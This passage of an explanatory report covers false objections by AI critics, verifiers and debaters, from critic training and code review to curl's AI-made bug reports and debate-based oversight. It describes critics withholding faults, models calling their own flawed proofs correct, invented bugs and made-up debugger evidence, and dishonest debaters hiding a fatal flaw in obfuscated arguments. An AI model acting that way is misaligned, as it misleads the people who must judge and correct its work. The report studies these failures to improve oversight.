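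Xi and colleagues found that each of these rewards made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. They plot these results without giving exact figures. To address this trade-off, they trained the critic in two stages. In the first, they rewarded it only for correctly judging whether the answer was right. In the second, they added the reward for a correct revision and kept a smaller one for the verdict.

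On MATH, a set of competition problems, this raised the share of correct verdicts from 66.5% for a critic trained only by imitation to 82.8%. The imitation-trained critic did barely better than one that rejected every answer, which would have scored 63.1% because only 36.9% of the author's first answers were right. The author's accuracy after revision rose less, from 44.2% to 48.6%. An answer counted as right if its final result matched the reference, so a critic could lose reward for correctly objecting to unsound reasoning.

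*RefCritic* (2025) also combines rewards for the verdict and for a successful revision, but a critic can earn both without naming a real fault. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) partly remedies this by having the author revise each answer several times and basing the critic's reward on how many of the new answers are correct. A false objection could still earn that reward if the author ignores it and keeps a right answer, or if it prompts the author to recheck a wrong answer and find a different mistake.

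*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique itself is relevant and useful as guidance. The second check should remove many critiques that had nothing to do with the improvement, provided it can recognise them.

### A code reviewer trained for precision

OpenAI trained its code reviewer to avoid false alarms because, as Trębacz and colleagues write, people bypass a safety tool that is slow or noisy, however good it is technically. They therefore accepted a modest loss in recall, the share of real bugs that the reviewer reports, in return for more reliable comments. This resembles a higher p in the incentive calculation above, though their account does not include the reward they used.

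People then evaluated comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5 with a default prompt saw only the changed lines and their context, and it found many important bugs but raised many false alarms. Comments from GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained for review, were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant. Part of the improvement came from letting the model read the whole codebase and run code, so it could check suspected bugs. Even without the review training, this access helped GPT-5 catch more critical bugs with fewer false alarms, and the training improved on that.

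The team trained this reviewer separately from the over-sensitive checks it uses to train a code-writing model. The team worried that a model trained to satisfy one shared checker might write overly cautious or stylised code, which would make the later review worse.

Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. On changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, the reviewer commented 36% of the time, and 46% of those comments led to an edit. Like other records of real use, these figures do not give a false-alarm rate.

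### Critics that learn to stay silent

A reviewer may be precise only because it makes few comments. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety. If the reviewer has learned to report only the faults it can easily prove, such a review is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Meta-verification can add to this danger. DeepSeek's rules give full marks to a report that names no faults, even when the proof has obvious errors, so only the score part of the reward discourages leaving errors out. For a proof with minor errors, the first reward gave 1 for the right score with an invented reason and 0.5 for approving the proof. The new reward gives 0 for the right score with an invented reason and still gives 0.5 for approval. A verifier that rates a minor error as likely but cannot find it now gets a higher reward by approving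 the proof than by inventing a reason.

DeepSeek also found that a model often failed to report faults in its own work. When asked to write a proof and evaluate it in one response, the model tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek then weighted the proof's score at 0.76 in the reward and the quality of the self-evaluation at 0.24. If the proof is worthless, the model now earns nothing for calling it correct and up to 0.24 for accurately describing what is wrong.

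Leading models differ greatly in how readily they object, even when they are about equally good at judging proofs. On all 888 proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 3.6% of the valid proofs and 37.9% of the flawed ones, while GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 21.1% and 73.3%. These figures imply similar sensitivities, about 1.5 for Claude and 1.4 for GPT-5.5, but very different criteria, about 1.1 and 0.1. Claude would look better on false alarms alone, but it missed more than three-fifths of the flawed proofs. The paper does not attribute the difference to the models' training.

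Of GPT-5.5's 95 false alarms, 94 came from excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. A reward that only penalised nonexistent faults would not discourage these exaggerated objections. The meta-verifier also has to check whether a real issue is serious enough to justify the score, as DeepSeek's rules require.

When the training labels are reliable, a developer can set the penalty for each mistake directly. If the penalty is w for a false alarm and m for a missed fault, the critic's best policy is to reject work whose chance of being flawed exceeds w/(w + m). With equal penalties, this threshold is 50%. If the penalty for a missed fault is four times as large, the threshold falls to 20%, and the critic will reject more sound work. A critic that cannot tell sound work from flawed work will still reject everything or approve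 everything, depending on which label is more common and which mistake has the larger penalty.

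## What happens when false objections are acted on

Suppose a critic rejects 20% of sound answers each time it checks them, and a system releases an answer only after five approvals in a row. If the checks are independent, a sound answer passes all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The other 67% of sound answers go back to the author with a complaint about a nonexistent fault.

The share that passes would probably be higher in practice, because critics such as the eight-pass verifier in the previous section reject mostly the same correct work each time.

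A rejected answer is not yet a spoiled one, because the author may keep it. The earlier formula for challenges to a model's answers applies here too, except that a critic challenges only the answers it rejects. Let a be the initial accuracy, r the share of rejected wrong answers that the author fixes, and s the share of rejected right ones that the author spoils. With hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, one round of revision changes accuracy by

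(1 − a)Hr − aFs.

Suppose 80% of answers are right (a = 0.8), the critic objects to 90% of wrong answers (H = 0.9) and 20% of right ones (F = 0.2), and the author fixes 30% of the wrong answers that come back (r = 0.3). If the author also spoils half of the right answers that come back (s = 0.5), the round fixes 5.4% of all answers and spoils 8%, so it does more harm than good. If the author spoils only a fifth of them (s = 0.2), the round spoils 3.2% of all answers and is worth running.

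### Self-critique in puzzles and planning

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, measured both the false alarms and the damage. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and tasks in which a simple program can check any answer:

- In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24.
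- In graph colouring, it colours a network of points so that no two connected points match.
- In Blocksworld, it plans a series of moves that rearranges some blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning problem with the names disguised.

The model wrote an answer, then checked it in a separate query. If it found a fault, the next prompt contained the critique and the whole history of earlier attempts. This repeated for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, an infallible checking program replaced the model as critic. The table gives percentages, with accuracy measured on 100 problems per task.

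| Task | Valid answers rejected | Invalid answers accepted | Accuracy, one attempt | Accuracy, self-critique | Accuracy, checking program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7 | 10.4 | 5 | 3 | 38 |
| Graph colouring | 95.8 | 6.5 | 16 | 2 | 37 |
| Blocksworld | 15.5 | 18.6 | 40 | 55 | 87 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Self-critique raised accuracy in Blocksworld, where the critic had its lowest false-alarm rate. Accuracy fell on the other three tasks, but the drops in the Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld were only two and four problems, so they could be due to chance.

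The collapse in graph colouring is too large to be explained that way. The critic rejected almost everything and was slightly more likely to approve a wrong colouring than a right one. Its approval therefore carried no information, and if the later attempts had been as good as the first, about 16% of the final answers would have been right. Only 2% were, so the later attempts must have been worse. The critiques cited connections that did not exist and made false claims about the colours of points, which may have led the model away from good answers. The growing history of attempts may also have confused it, and the experiment does not separate these two possible causes.

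Besides raising false objections, the critic in the Game of 24 accepted about one wrong answer in ten, and the system stopped at the first answer it accepted. Given 15 wrong answers in a row, such a critic would accept at least one 81% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

The checking program raised accuracy on every task, but the detail in its feedback mattered less than one might expect. The table shows runs in which the program named the first error. On graph colouring, the model did about as well when the program reported only that the answer was wrong (38%), and when the researchers removed all feedback and repeated the original question up to 15 times until the program approved an answer (40%). Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from making many guesses and checking them reliably. Blocksworld was an exception, with 87% accuracy when the program named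 the first error, compared with 60% when it reported only that the answer was wrong and 68% with repeated guessing.

At about the same time, Huang, Chen and colleagues studied shorter, two-round self-correction on school mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The title of their 2023 paper states their conclusion: *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Today's models are far stronger, and the low false-alarm rates of recent reasoning models on school mathematics suggest that GPT-4's figures are out of date. But the damage would still build up from round to round in the same way whenever a critic rejects sound work and the author believes it.

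### When a false critique does no harm

Flawed critiques can still lead to better answers. In the training method described in *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its own answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers read samples from their largest model and found that its critiques were sometimes reasonable but "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms". The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers.

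There are two likely reasons. First, the original answers often did contain harmful content, so a critique could get the details wrong and still be right that the answer needed changing. Second, the model may not have needed a critique. When the researchers asked for a revision without one, small models did worse, but large models did about as well as they had with critiques.

Neither reason applies to work that is already sound. Even in this study, each further round of revision lowered the answers' scores for helpfulness while raising their scores for harmlessness, according to models trained to predict people's preferences. The researchers wanted some of that loss, since a helpful reply to a dangerous request is a bad one. But the scores pool all the answers, so they do not show how revision affected answers that were harmless from the start.

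A false critique of correct work is harmless if the author ignores it or makes a change that keeps the work correct. An author who believed all four comments on the `has_duplicate` function in the first section would replace the list with a set to address the exaggerated complaint about speed, and the function would be faster and just as correct. Renaming the variable wouldn't affect what the function does. The author would also look for the invented bug and find the supposedly misplaced line in the right place. Only the fourth comment would do damage, because following it would make the function raise an error on an empty list, which isn't what the programmer asked for.

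### False objections as training data

When a critic's verdict becomes a reward, the effect of a false-alarm rate depends on whether the false alarms follow a pattern.

Suppose the author model gets a reward of 1 when the critic accepts its work and 0 when the critic rejects it. Sound work then gets 1 − F on average and flawed work gets 1 − H, so the advantage of sound work is H − F. If H is 0.9 and F is 0.2, and the false alarms occur at random, the advantage is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect critic. Training will be slower and need more examples, but it will still push the model towards sound work. The graph-colouring critic would be useless for training, because its H − F was about −0.02.

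Now suppose the critic has the same false-alarm rate but always makes the same mistake. In a fifth of the tasks, the correct program returns False for an empty list, and the critic always rejects it for not raising an error. The critic approves every other correct program. F is again 0.2, but in those tasks the correct program always earns 0 and a program that raises the error earns 1. The model learns to write the wrong program, and does so more reliably with more training. Adding a second critic that misreads the request in the same way would not help.

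A developer cannot tell from the false-alarm rate alone which of these cases applies. Running the critic several times on the same sound work would show whether it keeps rejecting the same items, and sorting the objections by type would show whether they have a common theme. The results so far suggest that the objections follow patterns, since the same four kinds of complaint were the most common for all five models that Jin and Chen tested.

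Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, tested how false points in critiques affect training. In their system, a model writes a caption for a video, a trained expert criticises it, and the model revises it. They trained an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the captions and critiques. They then had AI models introduce one type of flaw at a time into the experts' critiques, and repeated the training.

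The inaccurate critiques were made by replacing a correct point with a wrong one or by adding a false one. For example, "The man is wearing black, not white" might become "the man is wearing blue, not white". Some of the false points were put into critiques of captions that needed no correction, so these were invented objections to correct work.

| Critiques used in training | Writing captions | Picking the better caption | Writing critiques |
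|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' critiques, checked by a second expert | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Experts' critiques before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Suggested fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| One correction left out | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| One false point put in | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |

The scores for writing captions and critiques measure how closely the wording matches an expert's version. In the middle column, a model trained on inaccurate critiques did no better than guessing (50%) at telling a better caption from a worse one. Its caption score was about the same as the 12.0 of a model trained on captions alone, so the false points had cancelled the benefit of including critiques.

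Leaving out a real correction did almost as much damage to the captions, so the results do not support using a critic that withholds objections. The experiment also included both false objections to correct captions and wrong corrections to flawed ones, and the results do not separate their effects. The score for writing critiques somewhat overstates the harm, because a model that has learned to add extra points will match the experts' wording less closely. The false points varied from caption to caption, so they were closer to random noise than to one repeated mistake, but such noise can evidently do serious harm if it is common enough.

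Cen and colleagues also trained the model on the damaged critiques, pairing correct captions with false critiques and teaching it to answer "No" when asked whether such a critique was accurate.

### Reports of security flaws in curl

False objections take up the time of the people who have to check them. The curl project, which maintains a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, has described this burden in unusual detail. In a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, dissected one AI-written report of a security flaw. The function it named did not exist, the crash it described did not happen, and the debugger session offered as proof was made up.

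In a May 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Stenberg wrote that the project had not yet seen one valid security report made with AI help. That July, in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he classed about 20% of the year's submissions as "AI slop" and about 5% as genuine vulnerabilities. At the two reports a week he mentions, that would be roughly 11 slop reports and three genuine vulnerabilities out of 54 submissions. Most of the invalid reports were therefore not clearly made by AI, although he suspected that many were.

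According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he estimated that one report in six used to describe a real flaw and that the share later fell to one in 20 or 30. The team went from dismissing five reports for every real flaw to dismissing between 19 and 29.

Stenberg blamed the money. The project paid between $500 and $10,000 for a confirmed flaw, while senders of false reports faced almost no penalty. In the incentive calculation from the previous section, p was close to zero, so even a tiny chance of fooling the maintainers made an invented flaw worth sending. The project first raised the penalty by banning people who sent AI slop. Reports kept coming, including seven within 16 hours in January 2026, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. The project removed the reward at the end of that month. In its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop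 bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the payments for encouraging people to "make up" problems. In a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program*, Stenberg also describes a "serious mental toll" on the people who had to answer the reports.

AI-assisted reports have since become much better. When the payments ended, Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. In *ignore the slop* (October 2026), he called AI-made reports "typically accurate and correct", though too wordy.

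The burden grew anyway. In his weekly letter, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg counted about ten new reports a day and said he had spent most of the week sorting them out. In his talk, he says each issue takes hours to days of work, and better reports take longer to assess. Many are exaggerated objections, which describe a real bug but overstate its importance for security. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a nonexistent function by searching the code, but has to work out what an attacker could do with a real bug before deciding it is harmless.

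The curl project has now changed its procedure to cope with vulnerability reports. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) announces that reports of low or medium severity will go on a public page, where outsiders can help assess them. Over the last few years, more than 90% of submissions quickly turned out to be below high severity.

These numbers don't give a false-alarm rate, because nobody knows how often someone ran an AI model on curl's code, got no report of a fault and submitted nothing.

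### Asking for a failing input

The simplest way to test an objection to a program is to ask the critic for an input that produces a wrong result. Jin and Chen suggest also asking for the exact requirement that the result violates. In the `has_duplicate` example, the first request would expose the invented bug, and the second would expose the objection about empty lists.

The judge has to run the input and not just read about it, because invented evidence can look like proof, as it did in the curl report with the made-up debugger session. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities that curl received in November 2026 from Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, an automated service for finding security flaws. The service included material for reproducing them and, in many cases, a suggested fix. The maintainers can use that material to check what the code does, though they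 still have to decide whether the behaviour is a security problem.

Requiring a failing input for every objection moves work from the judge to the critic. The critic also has to drop real faults that are hard to reproduce, such as those that appear only when two operations coincide, so the judge will miss them.

### Testing the proposed repair

A critic that cannot name a failing input may still propose a repair, and the judge can test that instead. Jin and Chen built their Fix-guided Verification Filter on this idea. It applies only when a model has rejected a program and supplied a corrected version:

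1. GPT-4o writes extra tests from the task description, to add to the benchmark's own tests.
2. The filter runs the original program and the repaired one on the tests.
3. If both pass and give the same outputs, the repair was unnecessary, and the filter accepts the original.
4. If the original passes and the repair fails, the model has broken a working program, and the filter again accepts the original.
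5. If the original fails and the repair passes, the objection was right, and the rejection stands.
6. If both fail, the extra tests may be wrong. The filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and has the model judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

For `has_duplicate`, a repair that only replaced the list with a set would lead to step 3. A repair that raised an error on empty lists would lead to step 4, provided a test expected False for an empty list.

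The table shows the percentages of false alarms and missed bugs before and after filtering, all with the prompt that asked for an explanation and a repair.

| Model | HumanEval: false alarms | HumanEval: missed bugs | MBPP: false alarms | MBPP: missed bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7 → 23.2 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 88.7 → 40.0 | 0.0 → 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0 → 5.8 | 7.8 → 6.4 | 30.1 → 10.2 | 11.1 → 10.2 |
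| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0 → 8.7 | 1.9 → 3.1 | 61.2 → 27.2 | 5.3 → 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3 → 27.4 | 4.9 → 6.1 | 90.8 → 23.6 | 1.5 → 1.7 |
| Mistral Small | 50.0 → 16.5 | 3.7 → 5.5 | 74.1 → 43.5 | 4.3 → 4.7 |

With the filter, false alarms fell on average from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, while missed bugs rose by about a percentage point or less. This is an improvement in telling good code from bad, not just greater leniency, since Claude's sensitivity (d') on HumanEval rose from about 2.2 to 3.2. Gemini's small drop in missed bugs must come from variation between runs, because the filter can only turn rejections into acceptances.

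But the filter had a large advantage that a reviewer often lacks. The benchmark comes with its own tests, and its reference solutions should pass all of them. A judge with those tests could ignore the critic, accept every program that passes, and raise almost no false alarms. The results are strong evidence that running a program works better than reading it, but much weaker evidence that the filter would work on code without good tests. Jin and Chen found the filter less reliable on QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow. False alarms there fell from 51.0% to 24.0% on average, but four of the five models missed 2.5 percentage points more bugs.

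The extra tests probably explain many of the remaining false alarms. If GPT-4o misreads the task the same way the critic did, it may write a test that expects an error for an empty list. The correct program then fails that test and the needless repair passes it, so the filter confirms an invented objection.

### Work that cannot be run

Stechly and colleagues could use a perfect checker because each of their tasks has an exact definition of success. A few lines of code can compare the colours at the two ends of every connection. No program can check in this way whether a summary is misleading or an argument leaves out an important consideration. Even in a proof, where a counterexample can show that a step is false, no comparable test can settle a complaint that the step needs more justification.

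The judge can ask for a second check of the objection, as meta-verification does. If the second check wrongly confirms 20% of false objections, independently of the first, the overall false-alarm rate falls from 20% to 4%, and a sound answer passes five rounds in a row 82% of the time instead of 33%. If the second check also confirms only 90% of real faults, the share of real faults caught falls from 90% to 81%. In practice, the two checks will share some mistakes. Giving the second checker the disputed passage and the original request without the critic's argument helps, because the critic's confident tone then cannot sway the verdict.

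Some objections to work of this kind are still matters of fact. Anyone can watch the video to check whether the man is wearing black, though this takes human time. Cen and colleagues had a second expert check every critique and revised caption, and training on the checked versions gave much better results than training on the unchecked ones.

Paying reviewers more for finding fault can easily create the problem that review is meant to solve. In one pay scheme, reviewers earned $15 for a set of ten videos if the first expert's work was good, and up to $35 if it was bad. As safeguards, the first expert could appeal against a correction, reviewers lost money when they were wrong, and managers inspected reviewers' work at random.

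## False objections in debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Debate rewards a critic for finding faults, but it also rewards an opponent for exposing faults that the critic makes up.

### The moves and the reward

A debate has five steps:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
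2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose the system that said the most useful true thing.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes each to win as often as possible.

Developers need the debates only for training. Afterwards, the system can simply answer the question.

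In an example from the paper, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If he is right, Alice's objection was false, and his reply gives the judge a reason to dismiss it.

Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and his co-authors say experiments have to settle whether this is true. When the work being judged is correct, the claim means that it is harder to defend a made-up fault than to expose it.

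### Why the opponent of a sound answer keeps objecting

Suppose Alice has given the correct answer and Bob a wrong one. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, Bob gets 0 for admitting his mistake, while an invented objection with a 5% chance of persuading the judge gets him 0.05 on average. A single critic can learn to stay silent if failed objections are penalized, but a failed objection doesn't lower Bob's score, because he would have lost anyway.

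The rules let Bob avoid this position if he recognises the correct answer at the start, because he can give it too and try to explain it better than Alice. Two equally skilled debaters with the same answer would each win about half the time, so attacking the correct answer would be the better strategy only if Bob could fool the judge more than half the time. But he loses this option once he has committed to a wrong answer, or if the developer has assigned him the role of critic. Even debaters who agree on the answer may invent faults in each other's reasons.

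Irving and colleagues compare a losing debater to a losing Go player, who starts a large fight because a small chance of winning is better than none. The judge could discourage this by giving scores instead of naming a winner. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1, and Bob, the losing debater, would get −0.2 for conceding because his answer was nearly right. A wild objection that scores 1 a tenth of the time and −1 otherwise averages −0.8, so Bob does better by conceding. If only winning counted, the same objection would raise his chance of winning from zero to 10%. However, scoring requires the judge to make finer judgements.

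Rewarding both debaters for honesty would remove one debater's reason to attack the other, but nobody can define honesty precisely enough in advance. Under an imprecise definition, the two systems could earn the reward by agreeing on the same falsehood. Irving and colleagues therefore keep the game adversarial. Debaters may still invent objections to sound answers, but the method can work if those objections fail to persuade the judge.

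### Ten weak objections or one

A debater can defeat a correct argument by raising many false objections. Under the rules of debate, a single real flaw defeats an argument, so the judge only has to believe one of them. If each of ten independent false objections has a 5% chance of persuading the judge, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

To prevent this, each debate follows a single line of argument, and a debater who switches to another loses. If Bob can press only one of the ten objections, his chance of success falls back to 5%. He will choose the most persuasive one, so the rule helps less if one objection is much stronger than the rest.

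In a small experiment in the 2018 paper, a dishonest debater won less often when it had to commit to one claim. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, and each revealed three of its pixels to a simple image classifier acting as judge. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a wrong one. The dishonest program won 25.6% of the time when it could get the judge to pick any wrong digit, but only 11.1% of the time when it had to name its digit in advance. However, the programs could not lie about the pixels, so the dishonest one could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to reveal.

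Limiting the number of objections does not make the remaining one easier to judge, so the debaters have to narrow it to something the judge can check. Suppose Alice says that there are 168 primes below 1,000, with 95 below 500 and 73 above. All three numbers are correct, but Bob says that the 73 is wrong. Alice splits that range at 750 and reports 37 primes in the lower half and 36 in the upper. Bob must say which of these is wrong, Alice splits that range, and they repeat the process. After about ten splits, the dispute concerns a single number. The judge checks whether it is prime, finds that Alice is right, and rejects Bob's objection without counting the primes.

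The same method can expose a false objection to a long proof. A critic claims that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the defender replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They continue until they have narrowed their disagreement to one small inference. The critic cannot keep rejecting one statement after another, because the original objection said where the first mistake was. Irving and colleagues think a judge might be able to check the last inference without understanding every term in it. They expect this idea to make readers uneasy, and they call for tests with people.

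Some objections don't lead to a single checkable step. If an answer rests on many pieces of weak evidence, a critic can always find one that might be wrong. The 2018 proposal has debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a critic may attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated its confidence in it. An objection that one study out of 20 may be mistaken then has no force against someone who gave that study only a 70% chance of being right. But people often judge arguments about probability badly, and a judge who already believes the critic's conclusion may accept poor reasons for it.

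### When neither side can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

A debater can build such an argument for a false conclusion F by choosing a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true. The debater then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but the opponent may not know which. The debater supports each claim with two more in the same way, which gives four claims, again with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which only one is false. A judge who checks 20 of them at random has about a 2% chance of finding it.

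The honest opponent can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. That objection is true, but the judge cannot check it.

The problem also arises when the dishonest side attacks a sound argument. The attacker claims that the argument has enough flaws to invalidate it, but that nobody can tell where they are. Barnes and Christiano point out that, to the judge, this looks almost the same as an honest attack on a flawed argument. In both cases, one side says that a long argument probably contains a fatal flaw, and nearly every step the judge checks turns out to be right.

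One example is RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody is known to have found. The honest side runs a test showing that the number is not prime, and supplies a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest side picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. The honest side knows that one of these claims is false but cannot say which without finding a factor. The dishonest side can reply to the honest proof in the same way, by saying that one of the proof's steps must be wrong but that it cannot say which.

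If the judge accepts such vague objections, it will reject sound arguments whenever someone claims to suspect a hidden flaw. If it dismisses them, it will let obfuscated arguments through. The judge can change how readily it rejects arguments, but it can barely tell the good ones from the bad.

A small doubt about each step is enough to defeat a sound argument. Two of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out had about 30 steps each when less than half finished. The two sides' largest disagreement about any final step was between roughly a 100% and a 96% chance that it was right. If all 30 steps must be right and each has an independent 96% chance, the whole argument has only a 29% chance of being right. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

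The honest side can still win if it can convince the judge that the critic would have found any real flaw. A critic who says that the `has_duplicate` function from the first section has a bug, but cannot name an input on which it fails, deserves little belief, because the function is only a few lines long. Even RSA-2048 is an easy case, because a critic can check the proof of the test much more easily than it can factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this reply works for an expert whose confidence comes from long experience rather than from an argument a layperson can follow.

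Researchers found a remedy for deliberate vagueness in cross-examination, which lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute. A critic who makes up an objection must either commit to the objection's details early or risk contradicting itself. UK AISI notes that more recent experiments with human debaters have not used cross-examination, and asks whether others can replicate its benefit.

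### Prover-estimator debate

An earlier way to deal with hidden flaws was to make the debaters write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation. But writing out every step gives up the main advantage of debate, that the judge needs to examine only a small part of the case.

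Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep that advantage by changing what the critic has to do. The critic becomes an estimator, which gives probabilities instead of naming a flaw. Its opponent, the prover, chooses which of those probabilities to challenge:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
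2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each smaller claim true or false, and a fixed rule works out whether the larger claim would then hold. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover named, and otherwise loses.
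5. The prover picks one smaller claim, and the process repeats from step 2 with that claim.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

The reward in each round, apart from a factor that makes later rounds count for more, is

A × (result − p),

where p is the estimator's earlier probability and the result is 1 for true and 0 for false. A is −1 if the prover called p too high, 1 if too low and 0 if about right. The estimator receives the opposite amount. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a 90% chance and the prover calls this too high. The prover gains 0.9 if the claim comes out false and loses 0.1 if it comes out true. If the estimator's probabilities for the smaller claims also imply 90%, these cancel out, and the prover gains nothing on average.

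An estimator can win against an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. If one of 1,024 claims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can assign each claim a small probability of being false and reject the conclusion. The prover cannot gain by challenging any one of these probabilities, because each is nearly right.

The same tactic also works against sound arguments. Suppose a correct proof has 30 steps, all of them necessary. The estimator falsely claims that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be wrong. This gives the conclusion no chance of being right, although each step has only a 3.3% chance of being wrong by the estimator's account. The prover can have the human judge confirm any step, but gains only 0.033 by doing so.

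To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of differing from the truth, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. The 30-step proof has ρ = 30. Their example of a more stable argument is one that concludes that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. An estimator has to reject a quarter of the supporting studies to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If it spreads its doubt evenly, it must give each supporting study a 25% chance of being wrong. The prover can then take one sound study to the judge and gain 0.25, so the false doubt carries a much larger penalty.

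The method needs stability to accept true arguments, but not to reject false ones. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover even if the argument is unstable. But if the prover knows only unstable arguments for a correct answer, the method rejects them, because it cannot distinguish them from false arguments of the same form. The paper describes this as erring on the side of safety, but this report counts it as a false alarm. The paper suggests that mathematical claims, which often depend on every step, might need machine-checked proofs instead.

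The guarantees also have practical limits. An honest prover with a stable argument is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of times the argument divides into smaller claims. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is about 0.0002, a very weak training signal. The bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims at each division. This factor is 4,096 for four claims and over a billion for ten. Three of the authors also found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper and corrected it by changing the definition of stability.

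*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested the method on reading-comprehension questions with small Llama models, from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and training hardly changed the prover. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims were barely related to the original one, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%. Guan and Hou say the result does not refute the theory, and they did not measure obfuscation. They also trained the estimator to match an AI checker's labels rather than to win, so the experiment does not show whether an estimator would learn to express false doubts. UK AISI's agenda calls for a trial with human participants. Its alignment team's 2025 list of open problems includes whether obfuscated arguments arise at all in debates between AI systems.

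### What judges' errors can show

Many experiments assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. The debater with the wrong answer has to attack the right one, at least by implication. If the judge picks the right answer, any false objections have failed. The judge's error rate is therefore an upper limit on how often false objections led the judge to the wrong answer.

The judges' error rate is only an upper limit on how often false objections mislead them, because judges also make mistakes for other reasons. The dishonest debater may have won by inventing evidence for the wrong answer, or the honest one may have argued badly. The error rate also doesn't show how many false objections the debaters raised, since a judge may recognize all of them as false.

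In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate hard questions about a text while the judge saw only short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time, so false objections decided at most 16% of the debates. Judges were right 74% of the time in consultancy, where a single expert argues for an answer that is correct in half the cases.

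In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters on similar questions. AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. False objections therefore misled the AI judges at most 24% of the time and the human judges at most 12%. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, which suggests that persuasion helped the honest side more.

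False objections are probably easier to refute when they concern a text the judge can't see, because the honest debater can quote from it. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested mathematics, code and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw but was less capable than they were. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate helped on the reading tasks but had mixed results on the others.

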